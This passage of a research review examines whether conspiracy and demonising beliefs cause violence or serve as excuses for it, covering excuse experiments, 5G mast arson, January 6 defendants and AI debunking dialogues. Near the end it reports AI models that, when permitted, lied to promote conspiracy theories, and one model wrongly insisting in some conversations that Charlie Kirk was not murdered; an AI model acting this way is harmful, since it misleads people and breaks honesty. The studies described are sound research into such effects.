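Petersen and colleagues and Mercier think that people often aim their justifications at others, not at themselves. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) separated the two kinds of justification. Its participants included American liberals who opposed the movement to cut police budgets, a view that could make them look racist to other liberals. All the participants read a newspaper article in which a criminologist argued that more police on the streets means less violent crime, then chose whether to post a message against the movement on Twitter.

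The two versions of the message differed only in whether they implied that the participant had read the article before or after joining the campaign against the movement. Both were true, because the experimenters had shown everyone the article twice. Participants were 11 percentage points more likely to post the "before" version, which let their followers think that the article had persuaded them. Since everyone had read the same article and already agreed with the message, persuasion cannot explain the difference. When the message supported a less stigmatized cause, the order made no difference.

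Conservatives behaved in much the same way when the message called for the immediate deportation of all illegal immigrants from Mexico. The excuse this time was a clip in which the television host Tucker Carlson said that illegal immigrants commit far more violent crime than citizens. About 47 per cent posted the message when it implied that they had seen the clip only after joining, and the share was 17 points higher when it implied that they had seen it before.

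Other participants then saw one of these messages and could deny its sender a one-dollar bonus. In the police experiment, 47 per cent denied it when the sender had no excuse, and 7 percentage points fewer when he had one. They also thought a sender with an excuse was more likely to have let the experimenters donate to an organisation for black Americans. The deportation message made observers much angrier, and 80 per cent denied the bonus, but the excuse again lowered the share by 7 points.

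Such an excuse lowers c, the risk of punishment in the earlier inequality, without changing anyone's conscience or fears. This is the clearest experimental support for Mercier's idea that people adopt reasons for what they already want to do. But the excuse protects a speaker only if his audience thinks the article or clip might have changed his mind, so it would fail if everyone believed the motive-first account.

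An excuse also protects people less if only a bigot would have come across it. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore argue that prominent people who repeat a claim help those who already agree with it, who can then say they heard it without looking for it. They offer this as one reason why mass propaganda against minorities may have larger effects than persuasion experiments would lead us to expect. In Toulouse, priests read questions about the Calas murder from their pulpits, so every churchgoer had a respectable source for the accusation. RTLM did the same for Rwandans who wanted to call their neighbours accomplices of the rebels.

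Posting a message is much less serious than assault, though, and people would forgive an unpopular opinion more readily than arson. Most observers who were willing to punish the sender still did so when he had an excuse. An excuse might matter more where the audience already half agrees with the act, as some neighbours do before a pogrom, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Correcting what people think of their opponents

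If false beliefs cause the wish to harm, correcting them should weaken it. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) tried this with Democrats and Republicans in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*. A *metaperception* is a belief about what other people think. Members of each party thought their opponents' support for political violence was several times greater than it was. When participants learned the true figures, their own support for violence against the other party fell by about a third, and it was still lower in a follow-up survey about a month later.

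The participants believed a mild demonising story, that the other side was ready to attack them, and their support for violence fell when they learned that it was exaggerated, as the persuasion-first account predicts. But most of their support remained after the correction, which fits better with the view that false beliefs and hostility reinforce each other. We also can't tell why support fell. Some participants may have become less afraid, as person B would if he learned that the wells were clean. Others may have lost an excuse, since it became harder to defend violence by saying that the other side would do the same.

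Researchers have done similar work where the violence is real. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes studies in which most Jews and Arabs opposed violence between them but thought the other group opposed it much less. Jewish and Arab citizens who learned how strongly the other group opposed violence became more opposed to it.

American researchers have since disagreed about how dependable such corrections are. Voelkel and Willer (2024) and many colleagues tested 25 treatments. Ten reduced support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and five of those ten corrected a misperception. One of the researchers told the Niskanen Center that correcting people's views of their rivals had been the most effective way to improve democratic attitudes. But Druckman (2023), who worked with Mernyk on the original study, found in *Correcting misperceptions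 of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information.

*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (Dias and colleagues, 2024) reviews 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and finds weak evidence that corrections work. Its own experiments, with 2,846 participants, changed what people believed about the other party's members, policies and support for undemocratic practices. These changes did not consistently affect how much participants disliked the other party or supported violence against it. However, the experiments corrected different beliefs from the ones in Mernyk's study. Someone who learns that opponents respect elections more than they thought may still expect those opponents to attack them.

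Dias and colleagues also surveyed 9,810 Americans over a year. A person's estimate of how many opponents supported violence or undemocratic practices often changed by 16 to 23 points between surveys, while their hostility to the other party stayed fairly constant. If the estimates caused the hostility, the two should change together. This supports the motive-first account, unless people were guessing at numbers they had never thought about while their underlying view of the other party as dangerous stayed the same.

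People also hold absurd beliefs about their opponents that do not accuse them of anything. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* describes research in which Americans guessed that 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2 per cent, and that 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was 6 per cent. Correcting these errors reduced hostility in that research, but changing beliefs about the parties' members had no consistent effect in the experiments by Dias and colleagues. Beliefs such as these also give people no reason to fear that their opponents will kill them.

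### From tokens to killing

The students in the first corruption game earned a little under ten dollars, about the price of three lunches at the university. Keeping a few tokens takes little excuse, so the moral objection m in the earlier inequality starts close to zero. A man who wants to burn down his neighbour's house has far more to justify, and he may distort his beliefs much more to do it. These games could therefore greatly underestimate how much a motive can distort belief.

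The experiments could also overestimate the effect of motives on belief, because the accusations in them were reasonable. Most of the Argentine sellers had taken the payment, and an allocator could guess this by asking himself what he would have done. The debaters disagreed about statistics that few people know. None of the experiments on motives tested an absurd belief, such as that a neighbour kills children for their blood. If Williams is right that people need reasons even for convenient beliefs, a motive strong enough to sway a guess about corruption might still fail to make anyone believe in ritual murder.

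Paying people for accurate answers also makes these experiments unlike village life, where someone who falsely accuses the weak suffers little for it. The debaters provide only weak evidence that this difference matters. Their confidence in their own side fell somewhat when the prize for accuracy was ten times as large, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

Survey answers about violence are also a poor guide to action because vague questions and inattentive respondents greatly inflate the number of Americans who seem to support political violence, as Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022. Some of the fall in support after a correction may therefore reflect people answering more carefully. *Mind the Gap* cites a rarer kind of experiment, in which participants could hurt someone with a blast of loud noise. Americans were more willing to inflict pain on political opponents.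 The experiment measured an act, but the experimenters had permitted it and the pain was brief.

Average opinions may tell us more about bystanders than about attackers, because the few people who are ready to kill may ignore a correction that changes everyone else's answers. But attackers also depend on neighbours who stay indoors, and who are probably more like survey participants, with mild opinions and little wish to hurt anyone. If a correction lasting a month made these neighbours readier to object, it could save lives in a place like southern Rwanda, where killing began within three weeks of the president's death. But officials and broadcasters there were telling people the opposite throughout, and Druckman found that corrections fail when people hear competing information.

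## Conspiracy belief: surveys, incidents and attempts at correction

A *conspiracy theory* explains an event as the secret work of powerful and malevolent people. Examples include the charge that Jews had poisoned the wells and the plot described in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. Researchers cannot question the citizens of Strasbourg of 1349, but they can ask people who hold such theories today whether they approve of violence, and can try to argue them out of the theories. They usually find that believers are somewhat more willing than other people to approve of violence. It is much harder to find out whether the beliefs cause this approval or whether people inclined to violence adopt the beliefs.

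### Burning phone masts

In the spring of 2020 a theory spread that 5G mobile phone networks were causing Covid-19, and people in several countries set fire to phone masts. On 10 April, Jolley and Paterson (2020, *Pylons ablaze*) surveyed 601 Britons. They showed participants a news report about mast fires in Birmingham, Liverpool and Melling, and asked whether the fires were justified and how likely participants were to do such a thing themselves. They also asked about violence in general, for instance whether participants would use force to assert their interests.

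The table shows how strongly the answers were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that two answers are unrelated, and 1 means that whoever scores higher on one always scores higher on the other.

| Attitude | Correlation with belief in the 5G theory | Correlation with a general tendency to suspect conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| The mast fires were justified | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| I might do the same | 0.31 | 0.18 |
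| Violence in general can be justified | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| I would use violence in general | −0.04 | 0.17 |

The last two figures for the 5G theory are no different from chance. People who blamed 5G for the pandemic were more willing to approve of burning masts, but no more willing to approve of other violence. This counts against the idea that the theory simply attracted violent people. It doesn't rule out a narrower motive that came first, because someone who already feared radiation from masts, or hated the sight of them, had a reason to welcome the theory.

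Jolley and Paterson thought anger explained the link. But by their own estimates, each extra point of belief went with 0.44 more points of approval for the fires, and anger accounted for only about 0.01 of that 0.44. They had asked how angry people felt at that moment, about anything, and suggested that later studies measure anger at a particular group.

Very few participants wanted to burn a mast, and the average answer to that question was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 7. The news site ZDNet counted 61 suspected arson attacks in Britain by the end of April, according to *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’*, a study of how the theory spread on Facebook. Nobody knows who started most of the fires. But *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* reports that people who harassed telecoms workers in Britain, and others who kidnapped technicians in Peru, said they acted because of the dangers of 5G.

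The same article gives two estimates of the share of people who were convinced. In a British survey, 1.8 per cent agreed completely that 5G caused the virus, though the survey offered four ways to agree and only one to disagree. A Norwegian survey with balanced answers found 0.7 per cent. Applied to British adults, these figures imply very roughly 6,000 to 15,000 firm believers for every suspected attack. Mercier would expect most of them to do nothing. But the attacks increased in the weeks when celebrities were spreading the story, and it is hard to see why so many people would have wanted to burn masts that month if they had not heard it. Frightened people had also just gone into lockdown, so the pandemic may have contributed to both the belief and the fires.

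### Forty-four theories

One theory about masts may be unusual, but *The relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs and political violence* (Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski, 2024) covers 44 theories, using American surveys from 2020 to 2022. Respondents were asked whether violence is sometimes an acceptable way to express disagreement with the government. Belief in 42 of the theories was positively correlated with agreement, and the average correlation was 0.30. The highest correlation, 0.51, was for the claim that people have deliberately exaggerated the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

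This pattern could arise in more than one way. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people believe a theory, and that 30 of the believers approve of violence, compared with 90 of the other 900. Perhaps 10 of the believers already approved of violence and the theory persuaded another 20. Or perhaps all 30 already approved and took up the theory because it suited them. The survey would give the same results either way. Enders and colleagues also suggest that some people have antisocial personalities that make them both more violent and more willing to say things that others find shameful.

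Some of their findings point towards that last explanation. In 2022 they surveyed about 2,000 people, asking whether they had committed violence for a political cause and whether they had shoved, hit or threatened anyone in an ordinary disagreement during the past year. Conspiracy beliefs were as closely linked to ordinary fights as to political violence, with an average correlation of 0.30 for each. Believing that corporations are poisoning our food gives someone a reason to attack a corporation, but not to hit someone in an argument about parking.

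Unpopular theories had the closest links to violence. Enders and colleagues think people disposed to violence are drawn to theories that most others reject, though such theories may also do more to encourage violence. Careless answers could produce the same pattern. If 20 careless respondents agreed with everything, they would be a third of the apparent believers in a theory that 40 others held, but only 4 per cent of those in one that 500 others held. Enders and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or rushed through the survey, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

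The correlation between support for political violence and a general tendency to suspect conspiracies also rose, from 0.14 in 2012 to 0.43 in 2022, while the average level of suspicion stayed much the same. Because the surveys didn't follow the same people over time, they can't show whether suspicious people became more supportive of violence or supporters of violence became more suspicious.

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by assigning the belief at random. Researchers cannot ethically or practically turn people into conspiracy theorists, so Imhoff, Dieterle and Lamberty (2021), in *Resolving the Puzzle of Conspiracy Worldview and Political Activism*, asked participants to imagine being one. Some imagined being sure that hidden powers controlled politicians like puppets, some imagined sometimes suspecting it, and others imagined trusting the government. They then said how likely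 they would be to take each of 20 political actions, from legal ones such as demonstrating to crimes such as vandalism. The final samples were 138 people recruited in Germany and 255 in the United States.

In both countries, people who imagined a world run by conspiracies were less willing to take lawful action and more willing to take illegal action than those who imagined trusting the government. The differences were large, at about one standard deviation, a standard measure of how much answers vary. Lawful action remained more popular than illegal action overall.

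The experiment shows that unlawful action makes sense to ordinary people once they accept the premise, since voting achieves little if politicians are puppets. But Mercier claims that people who profess such theories usually don't work out what follows from them, and in the experiment participants were told to do so. Imhoff and colleagues also measured how strongly participants themselves suspected conspiracies, and this made no reliable difference to their answers.

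### Following the same people

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can show whether belief or the wish to harm changes first. One of the few on conspiracy theories, *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often*, found that these beliefs change only occasionally. A belief that stays the same for years can't by itself explain why someone became violent in a particular month.

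The most useful panel surveys concern vaccination. *Do Conspiracy Theories Shape or Rationalize Vaccination Hesitancy Over Time?* reports panel surveys that followed people in the Netherlands and the United States through the 2021 Covid-19 vaccination campaign. Dutch participants who were less willing to be vaccinated at the start later became more likely to accept conspiracy theories. One of the researchers, the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen, told PsyPost that the results gave some support to both directions of causation but "more consistently support the 'rationalizing' idea" (*New psychology research upends traditional views on conspiracy beliefs and vaccine hesitancy*).

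Mercier proposed this order for vaccine refusal too, with reluctance first and the theory after it. PsyPost's *Rationalizing vaccine hesitancy* describes later studies led by the psychologist Daniel Jolley, who ran the survey about phone masts, of whether fear of vaccines makes people accept conspiracy theories about them. However, *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* uses an American panel that began in 2018 and measured people's distrust of institutions before anyone had heard of Covid-19. It presents this distrust as a forerunner of opposition to the vaccine. So reluctance may lead people to a particular theory, while a more general suspicion comes before both. Fear of a needle is also a very different motive from a wish to hurt a neighbour.

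Panel studies of violence have been less informative. Researchers in Zurich have followed young people from age 13 to 24 and measured their violent extremist attitudes since age 17. But they first measured the tendency to suspect conspiracies at 24 (*Shattered Safety?*), so they can't tell which came first. Van der Velden, van Dam and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel in *Physically aggressive conspiracy believers often faced various psycho-social problems*. They found that these believers had often had earlier problems, such as severe anxiety, debt or traumatic experiences, which could have led to both the aggression and the belief. Uscinski and co-authors (2022) argued that there was no robust evidence for claims that conspiracy theories cause behaviour, and for violence that is still a fair judgement.

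### One man at a pizza restaurant

The Pizzagate story, about Hillary Clinton and a Washington pizza restaurant, spread online shortly before the November 2016 election. On 4 December, Edgar Maddison Welch, a 28-year-old father of two, drove from North Carolina to the restaurant with a rifle.

Welch had tried to persuade friends to join him. Customers and staff fled as he searched the building. He shot at a locked door, found only a storeroom, and surrendered to the police. The restaurant had no basement. He told *The New York Times* afterwards that "the intel on this wasn't 100 percent", and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

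Nothing known about Welch suggests that he had a grudge against the restaurant or wanted to attack anyone before he heard the story. He searched for the children to check the accusation, and stopped when he didn't find them. He matches Person B in the earlier illustration, who acted because of a supposed threat, and the persuasion-first account explains him well. Under the motive-first account, we would expect him to have hurt someone anyway or found another excuse.

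Welch was also very unusual. If the story had persuaded most of its believers as it persuaded him, many more would have turned up armed. We don't know why it affected him so differently. The reason may have been something in his character, in which case the violence needed both the story and a person ready to take it literally.

### The Capitol

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming that he had lost the presidential election. For two months Trump and his allies had falsely claimed that the Democrats had stolen it. Petersen, the political scientist who thinks rumours help hostile groups assemble, wrote that the rioters believed this misinformation because they wanted to storm the Capitol. MediaWell's *Why We Fight for Fractured Truths*, a review of research on misinformation and political violence, is closer to Voltaire's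 view. It describes false narratives that "transform grievances into political violence", though this wording also implies that the grievances came first.

Believing the false claim that the 2020 election was rigged was not enough to make people riot. Enders and colleagues note that about a third of Americans believe it, but some 2,000 people entered the Capitol, or roughly one for every 40,000 believers.

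The rioters' court files are the best source on their motives, but defendants had a reason to claim they had been misled. Lawyers for at least three of them planned to blame election misinformation, according to MPR News' *Defense for some Capitol rioters* (2021). The rioters' writings from before the attack are therefore more useful than their statements after arrest, and the files contain a good deal of both.

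Donovan, Fagan and Lee (2022), in *President Trump Is Calling Us to Fight*, went through documents on 417 January 6 defendants and recorded every reason given for taking part. Support for Trump and the belief that the election was rigged each appeared for 86 defendants (21 per cent). About 8 per cent wanted a revolution, a civil war or secession, 7 per cent wanted to be part of history, and 6 per cent showed a general interest in violence. These figures are probably too low, because FBI agents wrote most of the documents to show what a defendant did, and many don't mention a motive. McCarthy (2021), in *Misinformation and the Jan. 6 insurrection*, reviewed the cases of about 430 defendants for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found signs of false beliefs in about half.

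The posts from before the attack suggest that many of the rioters sincerely believed the election was fraudulent. Two days earlier, a gun-shop owner wrote on Facebook that if Trump said the election was rigged, "I'll bet my life on him being right." He was writing for people who largely agreed with him, so he had little need for an excuse. Only five of the excerpts Donovan and colleagues collected came from people who went to protest against the result without necessarily calling it fraudulent. If the rioters had only wanted to keep Trump in power and used the fraud claim as a pretext, we might expect more of them to have told their friends so.

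Sincerity doesn't settle which came first, because people can sincerely believe what suits them. The rioters already supported Trump, and Donovan and colleagues think that most of them also feared losing their status and way of life. But wanting Trump to win is common and lawful. Someone who thinks the election was stolen can see storming the Capitol as defending an elected government rather than overthrowing one. Many of the defendants who worried about fraud seemed committed to free elections, and for them the false claim turned an ordinary political loyalty into a reason for violence.

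Petersen's account fits some of the others better. Members of the Proud Boys and Oath Keepers, two right-wing groups, had prepared for violence, and one defendant texted a friend that the country needed to split up and that they should be the ones to "kick it off". The election gave such people an occasion for violence. The files also contain support for Voltaire's idea about obedience. Donovan and colleagues found 35 statements from defendants who thought they were following Trump's orders. One wrote that Trump had "called us all to the Capitol", and added "Sir Yes Sir!!!"

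McCarthy's account of Jeffrey Sabol, a geophysicist from Colorado, shows how hard it can be to classify one person. Friends described a quiet man who helped stranded drivers, and a retired schoolteacher who volunteered with him said he had never seemed a fanatic. But his former wife said he became obsessed with politics after Barack Obama's election in 2008, and his sister thought he lost his bearings when their brother died in 2014. By January 2021 he had seen videos that supposedly showed election workers mishandling ballots, and he was sure that voting machines had been corrupted. He went to the Capitol in a helmet, carrying zip ties, and helped drag a police officer into the crowd. His dislike of Obama might count as the prior motive, though he had lived with it for twelve years without attacking anyone.

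Evidence about where the protesters came from helps to separate loyalty to Trump from belief that the election was stolen. *Profiling Insurrection* used location data from 40 million mobile phones to estimate how many protesters came from each area. Turnout was much higher from states that Trump had narrowly lost, and from counties where he led the count on election night before Biden overtook him. The county effect came from politically isolated communities. A late change in the count made the story of stolen votes look more plausible, and it happened for reasons unrelated to anyone's wish to storm the Capitol. However, a narrow defeat is also more painful than a heavy one, and the data cover everyone who went to the protest, most of whom didn't riot.

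In one of the two studies in *The Roles of Conspiracy Theories and Political Participation on Justifying Violence* (2026), researchers tried to produce the effect directly by having people read a text promoting the claim of election fraud. According to PsyPost's *Trump voters who believed conspiracy theories were the most likely to justify*, the text changed their belief slightly and did not increase support for political violence overall. But among those who read it, politically active people were more likely than inactive ones to justify violence, and this difference was larger than among people who hadn't read it. This resembles the results for German radio, where a message had the most effect on people already inclined towards it.

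### Arguing with believers

If conspiracy theories are only excuses, evidence against them should make little difference. Most earlier corrections did have modest effects, especially on committed believers, but in 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported much larger ones. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and an AI model then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was about as large two months later.

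Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) tried to find out why this works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after, starting at about 80.

| What participants received | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| The original kind of conversation | 10.9 points |
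| An AI told to inform them, not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| A conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| A warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| An AI told to persuade them without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The original kind of conversation | 14.6 |
| A single message tailored to their reasons | 11.8 |
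| A conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. People who trusted AI less were harder to persuade, but still changed their minds a good deal. The conversation also worked on people who said that most of their friends and family shared the belief. This matters where a whole community accepts an accusation, since Druckman found that corrections about political opponents failed when people also heard competing information. Participants in the 2024 study went back to their usual friends and news for two months, but their belief stayed lower.

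Costello and colleagues write that such results may complicate, or even contradict, the view that conspiracy believers are insensitive to evidence because they have other motives, and they cite Mercier as one source of that view. But Mercier's theory of open vigilance predicts that people will respond to good arguments, and a machine that answers each person's own reasons is a nearly ideal way to supply them. Williams's theory also predicts the result, because taking away people's reasons should weaken even a belief that suits them.

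On the motive-first account, people who lose one excuse should find another. The evidence is mildly against this. In the 2024 study, belief in other popular conspiracy theories also fell, by about 2.5 points, when it should have risen if participants were looking for replacements. But the researchers didn't check whether participants found a new accusation against the same supposed culprits, which is what someone with a grudge would want.

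Many of the theories people named may also have had little to do with a grudge. People who doubt the official story of President Kennedy's assassination, for example, usually have no neighbour to blame for it. Enders and colleagues found that popular theories like this one have the weakest links to violence, so success in correcting them is weak evidence that blood libel could be corrected. Most participants also still leaned towards their theory at the end. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false.

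AI can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers allowed several leading models to lie and told them to argue for conspiracy theories. The models raised belief substantially, and participants trusted them more than the models that argued against the theories. Later corrections reversed the increase. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. This is direct evidence for the persuasion-first account's claim that a stranger can talk people into an absurd belief, but it provides no evidence for the account's other claim, that they then harm someone because of it.

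### Whether conduct changes too

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, came closer to testing the second half. They recruited people who suspected a conspiracy in the days after two shootings, the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. An AI model argued with some of them, while others read a list of facts or chatted about cats and dogs. Because few facts were available yet, the model relied more on urging caution after the attack on Trump. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, it wrongly insisted that he hadn't been murdered.

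Even so, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the group that discussed pets. The researchers then asked participants in the Kirk experiment four questions about political violence, such as whether it was acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers averaged about 12 both for people whose belief had fallen and for those who had discussed pets.

Support for violence was already so low that it could hardly fall, so this result doesn't show that belief has no effect on violence. Most of these people rejected political violence even though they suspected a conspiracy behind a political murder. The lasting effects were weaker than in 2024. A month later, people who had argued with the AI were no less likely than others to suspect a conspiracy behind a shooting at a church in Michigan. They believed other popular theories slightly less, but this difference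 was no longer reliable once the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the study.

Someone who stops believing an accusation may also stop spreading it. In the 2024 study, participants said afterwards that they were more willing to argue with other believers, but this was only a stated intention. In the experiments that also promoted conspiracy theories, participants wrote mock social media posts. Arguing against a theory greatly improved the posts, whereas arguing for one had little effect. Nobody in these studies was close to attacking anyone, so they can't show whether a conversation would have stopped Welch.
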